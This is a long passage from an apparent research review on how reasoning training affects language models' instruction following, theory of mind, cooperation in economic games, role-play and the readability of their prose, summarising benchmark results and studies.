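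Six open reasoning models followed instructions 57.3% of the time on average in the visible reply, but only 15.6% of the time in the reasoning. The best of them, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, did so about 25% of the time in its reasoning and 78.7% in its reply. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model reasoned in JSON or entirely in capitals. Some of the successes may be accidental, because Kwon and colleagues set the word limit so that about a fifth of one model's reasoning traces would meet it without any instruction.

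Many users have little reason to care about this failure, because they read the answer rather than the reasoning, which many products hide or shorten. The bereaved daughter doesn't mind if the model considers the word "passed" and rejects it. A model that reasons in words can also hardly plan to avoid a word without mentioning it. Kwon and colleagues concede that the rules about capitals and commas are less realistic than the others.

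They make a better case for the rest. A customer who pays for every token may want shorter reasoning, and someone checking the model's work needs the reasoning in a language they can read. An engineer may want to process the steps automatically. Kwon and colleagues also argue that models are easier to audit for shortcuts when their reasoning follows instructions.

This probably happens because training with verifiable rewards puts little weight on how the reasoning is written. Kwon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Its score for following instructions in its reasoning rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, the instruction-following score rose to 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. They attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting and to training examples unlike the test questions.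 A better set of examples might avoid the loss, but they didn't show that it would.

### Scores of current models

By late 2026, the best reasoning models did well on IFBench, a successor to IFEval that tests 58 kinds of checkable instruction, chosen to differ from the ones that models usually practice. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranks xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. Models can evidently go through extensive reasoning training and still follow most instructions of this kind. The scores can't show whether the same models would have done even better without that training.

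General ability doesn't guarantee a high score. Dataconomy's *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis data from June, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 63.5% at its highest reasoning effort. That is about 20 points below Grok 4.3, although Fable 5 did very well on science and coding tests. The gap could reflect how much each company trains on such instructions, or how its model handles an awkward formatting rule that conflicts with a good answer.

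IFBench also covers only instructions that a program can check, such as word limits or bans on commas. Early users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained mostly that it misjudged what they wanted, and a model can do that while following every such instruction.

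## Understanding other people, cooperating and playing a role

To judge what someone wants, a model has to work out what that person knows, believes and feels, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. This ability is more like mathematics than most social skills are, because many of the standard test questions have one right answer that a model can reach step by step. Reasoning should therefore help here if it helps with any social skill.

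### A false-belief question

Suppose the bereaved daughter puts her finished letter in a desk drawer and goes out. While she is away, her brother moves it to his bag. Where will she look for it when she comes back?

Suppose a woman last saw a letter in a drawer and doesn't know that her brother has since moved it to a bag. She will look in the drawer. A model that keeps track of the letter but not of what she has seen will get this wrong. Researchers call "Where will she look?" a first-order question because the answer depends on what one person believes about the world. The answer to a second-order question depends on what one person thinks another believes. If she saw the move through the window without her brother noticing, she will look in the bag, but he will expect her to look in the drawer.

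A fair test also needs stories in which the person saw the move and has a correct belief. Otherwise, a model could get full marks by always assuming that the person is mistaken.

### Three benchmarks that disagree

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. ToMBench has questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge, based on short stories. ToMATO has questions about what a speaker thinks or feels in a conversation between characters played by language models. In HiToM, several people move an object between containers, and some of them deceive the others. Its hardest questions are fourth-order, such as "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cal thinks Dee thinks the pepper is?"

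Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Pair | What differs | ToMBench | ToMATO | HiToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | Thinking mode | 67.4 / 72.9 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 55.8 / 48.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | Thinking mode | 75.4 / 77.5 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 58.6 / 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Different models | 76.3 / 80.1 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 69.4 / 54.9 |
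| GPT-4o and o3 | Different models | 79.7 / 81.8 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 60.7 / 74.7 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | Different models | 79.7 / 80.3 | 82.2 / 79.2 | 60.7 / 54.7 |

Reasoning models scored higher in every pairing on ToMBench, lower in every pairing on ToMATO, and lower in three of five on HiToM. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as the half point between GPT-4o and o3 on ToMATO. No row compares the same model before and after reasoning training, so the table can't isolate the effect of that training.

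Differences between the questions explain part of the disagreement. On ToMBench's belief questions, which are closest to the letter in the drawer, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6% to 83.3%. The answers to ToMATO's questions are less definite. In one of its conversations, Liam tells his friend Ethan that he can see something is bothering him, and the model has to say how Liam feels. The options include that he is frustrated and worries that Ethan is hiding something, and that he is anxious about raising Ethan's money troubles. The first fits better because Ethan hasn't mentioned money yet, but nothing in the conversation proves it, and a model that reasons for long enough can make a case for either. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score on ToMATO's questions about intentions from 74.1% to 64.2%. Gong and colleagues suspect that long reasoning about such questions adds noise and can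 overturn a correct first impression.

The HiToM results are harder to interpret. R1 answered 76.2% of first-order questions correctly but only 19.6% of fourth-order ones, while V3 scored between 60% and 65% on every order from first to fourth. R1's wrong answers were mostly very long. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that slow thinking fails on complex social questions.

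A token limit could explain much of this. The researchers capped replies at 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed it. R1's errors are concentrated in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,000 tokens of English, so many of those replies may have been cut off before R1 gave an answer. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, above the 55.8% it got without thinking. They take this as evidence for moderate thinking, but forcing an answer would also raise the score if the cap had been cutting replies off.

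They also removed HiToM's 15 answer options and let models name the container themselves. R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and thinking Qwen3-8B's from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without thinking got slightly worse. In the reasoning they read, the models often tried to justify one of the options instead of following the story. A model with no options to discuss may also finish sooner, so the cap could have lowered the scores with options too. Either way, R1 and thinking Qwen3-8B can solve more of the puzzles than they did in the main test.

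As with instruction following, thinking changes some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, which the averages don't show. Of HiToM's 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B solved 58 both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without it.

### Reworded puzzles

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They gave psychological tests to GPT-5, R1, Grok 3 Mini and Claude, and ran Claude with thinking on and off. Claude got all the classic false-belief stories right in both modes, so they were too easy to show a difference. In a test with longer stories about who believes what, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

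The bigger difference came from 14 questions that slightly change familiar puzzles, a kind of question GPT-3 had failed. Claude scored 10 points with thinking and 7 without. The whole gap consists of six half points, which the graders gave when an explanation came close or when the model corrected itself after a follow-up question. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself and said that Jake had packed the box and must know about the toys.

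So Claude could already solve these puzzles without thinking, but was less likely to get them right the first time. De Haan and colleagues also interpret the results as greater consistency rather than a new ability. This is plausible, though 14 questions is a very small sample.

Thinking didn't help when the model mistook one puzzle for another. In another story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. The flower is in plain view, so Adu will see it when he comes back. Claude's reasoning treated this as a "classic false belief task", and it answered that Adu would go to the chest. Every other model also got this wrong.

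De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier benchmark results that compare different models. On a reworded set of stories about moved objects, GPT-4o answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions correctly and o1-preview answered all of them. On the true-belief questions, GPT-4o scored 80.5% and o1-preview only 36%. The same shift occurred within one model, o3-mini, at higher reasoning effort. From low to high effort, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, and its average stayed at 64%. It had apparently become more likely to treat people as mistaken, and a model that does this might tell people things they already know.

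Some reasoning models made a different kind of gain on FANToM, a test about conversations that some characters partly miss. A model gets credit only if it answers every question in a related set correctly. GPT-4o did so 11.1% of the time, R1 37.9% and o1-preview 44.4%, but o3-mini never exceeded 1.9%.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. De Haan and colleagues mostly used short puzzles that a careful reader can solve by deduction, and Claude's thinking mode made it somewhat more reliable on those. ToMATO tests judgments about tone and feeling, which thinking did not improve and sometimes made worse.

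### From test scores to real conversations

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), which shares some authors with the first study, examined whether higher theory-of-mind scores make a model better to talk to. It applied four methods that had raised the scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on existing benchmarks. Two were prompts, one telling the model to take the other person's perspective and one telling it to think about what might happen next. The other two were supervised fine-tuning and, for Llama only, reinforcement learning. All four target theory of mind directly, so the study doesn't test the effects of training on mathematics.

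The improved models then held conversations in nine kinds of task. On problems in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, overall accuracy changed by −1.8 to +0.3 points, and work on code and documents did not reliably improve either. GPT-4o's ratings for emotional support rose a little, from 7.37 to at most 7.58.

Finally, 100 people chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and ranked the models' replies over three rounds without knowing which model wrote each one. In the GPT-4o group, the original model came first 21.9% of the time and the most successful variant 29.1%. The rankings didn't differ significantly in either group. A study of this size could miss a modest preference, but gaining or losing a few points on a theory-of-mind benchmark may well make no difference that users notice.

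### A game about sharing

A model that understands other people won't necessarily treat them well, so researchers also test whether models cooperate, usually with games from economics. In a public goods game, four players each start with 100 points. Each secretly decides whether to keep them or put them into a common pool. The organizer doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, including those who put in nothing.

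| Other players who contribute | Your points if you contribute | Your points if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Whatever the others do, a player is 50 points better off keeping the points, because only half of each contribution comes back to the person who made it. But if all four players keep their points, they end up with 100 each, instead of the 200 they would each have if they all contributed everything.

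Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had eight models play this game 100 times each. They also used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can give the other 100 points, which are doubled, and a dictator game, in which one player decides how many of 100 points to give a stranger. In each cell, the figure without reasoning comes first.

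| Pair | What differs | Contributed in the public goods game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Different models | 96% / 20% | 95% / 16% | 50 / 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | Different models | 100% / 2% | 96% / 3% | 47 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Different models | 23% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 49 / 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | Thinking mode | 99% / 93% | 100% / 96% | 41 / 32 |

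The reasoning model was less generous in every comparison. But in the only pair that isolates the effect of thinking mode, cooperation fell by just 6 points in the public goods game and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. V3 was uncooperative without any reasoning, so something else in training can also make a model uncooperative.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to write out a set number of steps before it chose. With 15 steps, its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%, even though its weights hadn't changed. Asking it to reflect on its first choice and answer again cut the rate by more than half. Thinking can therefore make the same model much less cooperative, as it did with GPT-4o, though it barely changed how cooperative Claude was.

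Li and Shirado also measured whether models would give up points to punish someone who had taken from a third player. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 59%, but R1 punished slightly more often than V3, so the drop from GPT-4o to o1 doesn't generalize.

### What reasoning models do to a group

The researchers then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. Each contribution created 100 extra points, so a group could gain at most 4,000. Groups made up only of GPT-4o gained 3,932 on average, and groups made up only of o1 gained 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%. Their contribution rates gradually became more alike, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

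Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a more elaborate version with seven players and 15 rounds. Every round, each player receives 20 tokens and contributes some number c of them. With N players in the group, the payoff is:

payoff = 20 − c + 1.6 × (everyone's contributions) / N

If all seven players are in one group, each token a player contributes returns about 0.23 tokens to that player, who therefore again earns the most by contributing nothing. Before contributing, however, players choose between a group without sanctions and one where they can spend tokens to reward or punish each other. It costs one token to give another player one token as a reward or to take three away as a punishment.

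The four ordinary chat models averaged contributions of between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens and never gave five or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave five or fewer 69% of the time, and its groups gradually stopped contributing. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 9.2 tokens and gave five or fewer 51% of the time. These results compare different models, and o1-preview played the game only once.

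The same study's one comparison within a model doesn't fit its title. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, but it didn't become a better partner. At high effort, which also had only one run, the players swung between giving a lot and giving nothing, and they punished each other more. They ended up with an average of 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

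### Whether keeping the points is a mistake

A critic could say that o1 simply understood the rules, since keeping the points in a single round is the standard choice for a player who wants as many as possible. Li and Shirado's instructions didn't ask the models to help the group or to maximize their own score, and described trust and future interaction as uncertain. On this view, GPT-4o's 96% doesn't show social skill either. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback taught models like GPT-4o to favor generous answers.

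Some of the cooperation comes from miscalculating payoffs. Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, wrote that contributing everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The claim about its own payoff doesn't follow, since a player in a large group gets back only a fraction of each token it contributes. Llama also gave a sound reason, that a big contribution might earn it rewards from the others. By contrast, o1-mini correctly concluded that, without sanctions, giving nothing would leave it with the most tokens.

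The critic's defense is weaker for repeated games. When players don't know which round is the last, contributing as long as the others do can be the better strategy, and a group of o1 players that cooperated this way would have gained far more than 740 points. A player who calculates each round correctly but never tries to start such cooperation is missing something that many people understand without any theory. Still, o1 did respond to who its partners were, contributing more often with GPT-4o than with copies of itself.

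How a model should behave also depends on whom it is acting for. Someone who asks a model to bargain with a car dealer may want it to behave like o1, while a family sharing the cost of a funeral would not. A socially competent model would tell these cases apart, and ask when it isn't clear. Neither game tests this. The players can't talk, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffled the players' names every round, so nobody could make a promise or earn a reputation. The results are a reason to be careful about letting groups of such models manage shared resources, but they are weak evidence of how considerate a model is in conversation. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates don't describe current models.

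### Staying in character

To play a role, a model has to keep to what a character would know and want, and sound like that character throughout. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) tested 24 models on six benchmarks in English and Chinese. In one example, someone tells the film pirate Jack Sparrow that his boat has been stolen. GPT-4 Turbo, answering directly, replied "Not stolen, mate—temporarily misplaced." When it reasoned first, its Sparrow said that the ship had gone on a little adventure and that he would steal her back. The researchers preferred the first reply, though other readers might like both.

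In one study, researchers asked 17 ordinary models to play roles, first directly and then after reasoning step by step, so the study compared prompts rather than training. Reasoning first lowered scores more often than it raised them on four benchmarks, and raised them more often on two others. After examining failures by one small Qwen model, they blamed a drift toward formal, orderly language and the difficulty of reasoning while playing a role.

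They also concluded that models built for reasoning are unsuited to role-play and that DeepSeek's distilled models are worse than the originals. The table compares each model's chat version with its version distilled from R1. CroSS-MR is a multiple-choice test about characters' motives. CharacterEval uses a reward model to score replies in Chinese for qualities such as consistency and fluency. SocialBench tests knowledge of a character, speaking style, social preferences and memory. Its scores in the table are averages of its ten parts.

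| Chat version and distilled version | CroSS-MR | CharacterEval | SocialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 56.6 / 45.2 | 2.89 / 2.38 | 82.3 / 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1 / 47.0 | 3.08 / 2.70 | 85.3 / 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 61.8 / 50.1 | 2.96 / 2.69 | 83.6 / 82.9 |
| Llama 70B | 65.2 / 51.9 | 2.90 / 2.63 | 85.8 / 89.5 |

The distilled models consistently score much lower than the chat versions on CroSS-MR and CharacterEval. However, DeepSeek built the models in the first three rows from base models, so they may never have had the skills that the chat versions learned. The last row is the most informative, because DeepSeek built that model from the chat version. Distillation seems to have made it worse at judging motives and writing in character, while its SocialBench average went up.

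R1's own results are suspicious. It averaged 58.2 on SocialBench, below all four of its students. On English questions about what a character knows, it scored 47.2, while its eight-billion-parameter student scored 85.8. R1 is unlikely to know less about these characters than a much smaller model that learned from it, so the scoring program may have failed to read many of its answers.

QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, is another exception. It scored 62.0 on CroSS-MR, level with the chat model of the same size. It did very badly on two benchmarks that score a reply by how many words it shares with a reference answer. This is a poor measure of role-playing, because a good reply can share hardly any words with the reference, and any reasoning left in the reply would lower the score further.

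### Simulating a customer

Companies also need models that can play their customers, to train and test sales or service agents without involving real people. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models for this. Each simulated customer has a fixed background and personality, along with goals and moods that change during the conversation. Before every reply, the model works out what the agent is trying to achieve and which of the customer's concerns matter most. It then plans the customer's next move, updates the customer's levels of trust and patience, and adjusts the tone.

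The training began with supervised fine-tuning on examples of such reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for staying in character, sounding natural, acting on the plan and resisting manipulation. The researchers then tested the models on 220 Chinese exchanges in which an agent used tricks such as false urgency. GPT-4o judged the replies, and a lower score for robotic tone is better:

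| Qwen3-8B | Robotic tone |
|---|---|
| Thinking off | 86.4 |
| Thinking on | 31.4 |
| With instructions to reason about the customer's goals | 27.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 14.1 |

Turning thinking on lowered the score by 55 points, and training for the task then cut the remaining score by more than half. R1, with no special training for this role, scored 4.1, while two models that companies had built for role-play scored 78.6 and 95.0. This is nearly the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found. The tasks differ, though. A customer fending off a pushy salesperson needs a plan, and a model without one may just give polite stock replies. Over whole conversations, Qwen3-8B's score for playing its role convincingly was almost the same with thinking (85.2) as without it (85.6).

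Human evaluators favored the trained model less than GPT-4o did. They compared the larger, 32-billion-parameter version of UserLM-R1 with R1 on 120 whole conversations, and preferred UserLM-R1 in 44 and R1 in 48. UserLM-R1 did far better on the single exchanges with manipulative agents, which were closer to what the training had rewarded.

Sounding like a person is also easier than predicting what a particular person will do. *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three months of records from a short-video platform to test how well models could predict whether a user would watch, click or buy, and what the user would write to customer service. Turning thinking on made almost no difference to the results of Qwen3 models of several sizes, and some did slightly worse. Their reasoning was mostly generic and seldom addressed the particular user, such as whether that user had grown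 tired of a topic.

Chen and colleagues then had a larger model write reasoning in a fixed order, covering the user's profile, current state, interest in the item and likely way of deciding. They kept only the reasoning that led to what the user actually did, which left 9,881 examples from 200 people. Fine-tuning on these raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 34%, to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gain comes from training, whereas the earlier result compares thinking modes. The gain also reflects both a better way of reasoning and practice on real behavior. The right answers came from users' records, much as they come from stored solutions in mathematics.

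## Readability and natural conversation

A model that plays a customer only has to sound right, but an assistant also has to be clear to its readers. OpenAI's admission concerned only GPT-5.2, but many people feel that AI-generated text in general has recently become harder to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for the cause in sentence features that psychologists already associate with slow or mistaken reading. They open by describing a sentence of their own as "quietly eating its own reader-patience budget", which uses "eating" figuratively and strings together three nouns that hardly anyone has seen in a row before.

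### Features that slow readers down

Clark and colleagues counted the following features, shown here with examples from the models' replies.

| Feature | Why it can be hard | Example | Model and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause with "that" left out | Nothing marks where the clause begins | "behaviour the old code never reached" | Claude Opus 5.5, coding |
| Noun used as a verb | The reader may first take it for a noun | "calendar it" | Claude Fable 5, chat |
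| Thing doing what only a living being can do | The literal meaning doesn't fit | "the exact skills the worksheet hoped to teach" | Claude Opus 5.5, essay |
| Three or more stacked nouns | It isn't clear which nouns belong together | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Claude Sonnet 5, chat |
| Related words far apart | The reader has to remember the first until the second arrives | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | Claude Sonnet 5, chat |
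| Rare word sequence | The reader can't predict what comes next | "verified red" | Claude Opus 5, coding |

Opus 5 used the phrase "verified red" four times in one conversation, apparently to mean it had checked that its new tests failed on the old code.

Most of these features save words, so Clark and colleagues suspect that the models are compressing what they write. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and saying that a bug "bites" is shorter than saying that it causes a problem under certain conditions.

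Clark and colleagues also count plenty of English that is easy to read. They count "mirrors" and "cushions" as nouns used as verbs, and "the cell phone policy you are considering" as a clause without "that". They didn't ask people to read the texts or test how well people understood them, so a high count is a reason to expect difficulty but doesn't measure it.

### Comparisons with people and with paraphrases

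The texts came from nine leading or nearly leading models (four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and five small ones from the Llama and Olmo families. Twelve of the 14 models held ten casual conversations each, on subjects such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the user. The nine large models also fixed bugs in five software projects and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. All 14 wrote essays for seven school assignments.

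All nine large models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and also used more phrases like "the hopeful worksheet". In conversation, most of them also strung nouns together more often, left out "that" more often and put related words further apart.

The human texts used for comparison are a weak point, however. The only matched human writing for rare sequences and for things described as acting like living beings was essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The essays had scored at least 5 out of 6, but an experienced adult might also use more unusual phrases than a 13-year-old. For chat, Clark and colleagues used film and television subtitles, which are probably simpler than most explanations of whether to rent or buy a home.

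The second comparison avoids this problem by pairing each model's text with a paraphrase of it. A program translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English. In an invented example, "The deadline is eating our review budget" might come back as "The deadline is reducing the time for review". The meaning is roughly the same, so the model could have written the plainer version.

In all three settings, nearly all the large models used rare word sequences more often than their paraphrases did. They also generally used more nouns as verbs and described more nonliving things as acting like living beings. They seem to prefer dropping the optional "that", since they generally used more clauses without it and fewer with it. In chat and coding, they also generally stacked more nouns and put related words farther apart, but this didn't hold in the essays, where the differences were smaller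 overall. Each essay was a single reply, so Clark and colleagues speculate that long conversations encourage compression.

Translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, so they would probably make a good novelist's prose plainer too. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the simplification itself. Texts from the Llama models, the Olmo base model and the Olmo chat model changed little. But Olmo Think, the family's reasoning model, showed effects on rare word sequences as large as those of the leading commercial models.

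The study's best evidence about reasoning training comes from comparing the Olmo models, because models in the same family have more in common than competing products do. The effects on rare sequences were larger in the chat model than in the base model, and larger still in the reasoning model, Olmo Think. But Olmo Think also reasoned before each reply, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its training from the effect of that reasoning. Because of a technical fault, Olmo Think also wasn't told, as the other chat models were, that the conversation was casual, which might have made its chat replies a little stiffer.

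Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, scored lower on difficult features than Opus 5, the model it replaced, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the margins of error didn't overlap. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (The Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) concludes that the most advanced models are the hardest to read and that the effect grows with training for coding and mathematics. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 doesn't fit that conclusion neatly, and the evidence for the link to training comes mainly from one small Olmo model. The blog's claim that readability is a training choice is better supported.

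### A penalty for every token

Clark and colleagues blame a change in what developers reward. People generally write to communicate, so a model that imitates human text picks up habits that help readers. A verifiable reward doesn't penalize the model for confusing readers. Clark and colleagues also think a model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once, favors packing more information into fewer tokens.

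It isn't clear that RLVR pushes models to be brief. DeepSeek-R1's answers grew longer during training, and a reward for correctness alone doesn't favor brevity. But some developers limit or penalize length, and Clark and colleagues tested how a length penalty affects grammar.

They took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and gave it descriptions of events in a structured format, such as a mailing with a sender, a recipient and an object. The model had to write one English sentence containing every phrase. Each event had two natural wordings, and in three of the four types of sentence one wording was a token shorter. "Gave his wife a gift" is shorter than "gave a gift to his wife", and "knew the answer was wrong" is shorter than "knew that the answer was wrong". The reward was:

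R(x, y) = c(x, y) · f(y) − λ · |y|

Here c is 1 if the sentence describes the event correctly, f is 1 if it has the required form, |y| is its length in tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. With λ at 0.01, a correct sentence of 10 tokens earns 0.90 and one of 11 tokens earns 0.89. A wrong sentence of 10 tokens earns −0.10, so accuracy matters far more than length.

Some runs also had a KL penalty of strength β. In theory, such a run should end with:

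odds of the short wording after training = odds before training × exp(λΔ / β)

Δ is the number of tokens the short wording saves. If the model starts out using each wording half the time, β is 0.04, and Δ is 1, then a penalty λ of 0.01 should raise the share of short wordings to 56%, a λ of 0.03 to 68%, and a λ of 0.1 to 92%. As β approaches zero, even a tiny penalty should eventually make the model choose the short wording every time.

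The results were in line with this. With the KL penalty, the model moved gradually towards short wordings as λ increased. Without it, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time in the two types of sentence where the word was optional, however small the length penalty. People are more likely to include "that" when what follows is hard to predict, which is where it helps a reader most, so readers lose this help if a model always leaves the word out.

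The habit partly spread to sentences outside the training data. The model also began to leave "that" out of "sure that" and "so that". It came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only when trained without the KL penalty. The length penalty didn't affect its choice between active and passive sentences or between "to" and "in order to".

This experiment tests a length penalty without any training on mathematics problems. The changes concern small grammatical choices, and a sentence like "She knew the answer was wrong" is easy to read. The result could explain "verified red" or a hopeful worksheet only if the same pressure also changes vocabulary and imagery.

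The runs with neither penalty may be more relevant to ordinary RLVR. They rewarded only correct sentences of the right form, and their final use of the short wording ranged from 0% to 100%. So a reward that ignores style can change a model's style drastically, as people who think the loss is inherent would expect. But the direction of the change seems to have been random, so these runs don't support the idea that rewarding correctness by itself makes prose denser.

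The scoring method suggests that a length penalty could have stronger effects in real training. If 16 answers are all correct, but half earn 0.90 and half earn 0.89 because they are one token longer, dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, turns that difference into scores of +1 and −1. Clark and colleagues skipped this division to avoid exaggerating small differences, so their scores would be +0.005 and −0.005. Developers would largely avoid the distortion by dropping problems that the model always solves.

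A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on mathematics, one with a length penalty and one without, then have people read both copies' answers to everyday questions. Using a small model would make the test affordable.

### Other explanations for dense prose

Several other explanations would also fit the counts, but they are conjectures with at best indirect support.

One possible explanation for the dense style is that the style of a model's private reasoning carries over into its answers. Olmo Think's prose is consistent with this, as is the frequent use of words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" that Huan and colleagues found in the answers of a model trained to imitate reasoning. But Clark and colleagues ran the nine large models only with a medium amount of reasoning. Repeating the counts with thinking turned off, where possible, would show whether the dense style depends on the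 model reasoning just before it answers. If the style remained, either the training or something unrelated to reasoning could have caused it.

Another possibility is that models increasingly write for other models. An AI agent may pass notes to a second agent that can handle jargon and references to much earlier text more easily than a person can. The Physics arXiv Blog speculates that prose could drift much further if AI systems communicate only with one another. Clark and colleagues analyzed final replies to the user and left out what models wrote between steps of a coding job. If those working notes were much denser than the replies, it would be more plausible that models are writing for other models.

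Developers also use AI graders in training, and these graders may score dense prose higher. Mowshowitz's impression is that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at pleasing AI graders. The known biases of LLM judges mostly concern length, so they don't settle whether judges favor density, since a long answer can be dense or plain. A researcher could test this by giving a judge pairs of paraphrases with the same content and length, one of them packed with stacked nouns, and recording which it picks.

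Human feedback may also have contributed. Clark and colleagues mention earlier research that linked it to models' overuse of certain words, but they doubt that it explains the compression, because human raters tend to reward longer answers. Still, people comparing two short replies may enjoy a phrase like "calendar it" and only tire of the style after reading pages of it. But the chat version of Llama, which was also trained on human preferences, showed little of the effect.

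### Shorter answers that sound less natural

A separate study of vocabulary supports the finding that Opus 5.5 improved. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, compared articles by people with articles by ten models on 9,974 matched topics. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Graphite's measure of the difference in word use between model and human articles was 19% lower for Opus 5.5 (0.052) than for Opus 5 (0.064). Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people did.

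Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) also found that GPT's word choice has been moving away from human writing, while Claude's has been moving towards it. OpenAI and Anthropic both train heavily for reasoning, so that training alone can't explain why their models moved in opposite directions. Similarity to human word choice isn't a guide to quality either, since GPT-6 Astra, whose vocabulary moved further from people's, is the model whose writing Every's reviewers wanted to keep.

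Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the IFBench ranking, describes its AA-PersonalityBench test in *AI Model Evaluations* as a measure of how models communicate, whether or not they are correct. The test covers 30 judged traits, which the company combines into eight indexes, and 21 measured characteristics of the replies.

The models answer the same 900 English questions with no extra style instructions, as the Chinese outlet ifanr explains in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026). Many of the scores are percentiles, which rank a model against others. Naturalness also has a head-to-head score, which estimates how often a judge would pick one model's answer as the more natural of two.

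The results for Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2, look at first like a cure for many of the usual complaints:

| Measure | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per reply | 6.4 | About 0.05 |
| Giving the answer first (percentile) | 36 | 86 |
| Directness (percentile) | 60 | 86 |
| Informativeness index (percentile) | 96 | 47 |
| Information density (percentile) | 100 | 55 |

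Fable 5.2's answers were also 43% shorter than Fable 5.1's, but their estimated chance of being judged more natural was only 25%, where 50% would be a tie.

A judge biased towards longer answers could explain some of this. If the judgment is fair, a model doesn't sound more like a person when it drops its best-known habits and gets to the point faster. If someone asks whether 40 is too old to learn the guitar, a terse "No" and a recommended guitar would be direct, but they may want a little encouragement and a question about what music they like.

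The fall in information density is also relevant to the complaint about compressed prose. If density were the main reason AI writing seems unnatural, Fable 5.2 should have done better than its predecessor. But Artificial Analysis and Clark and colleagues may mean different things by density, and a reply can contain fewer facts but still express them in stacked nouns.

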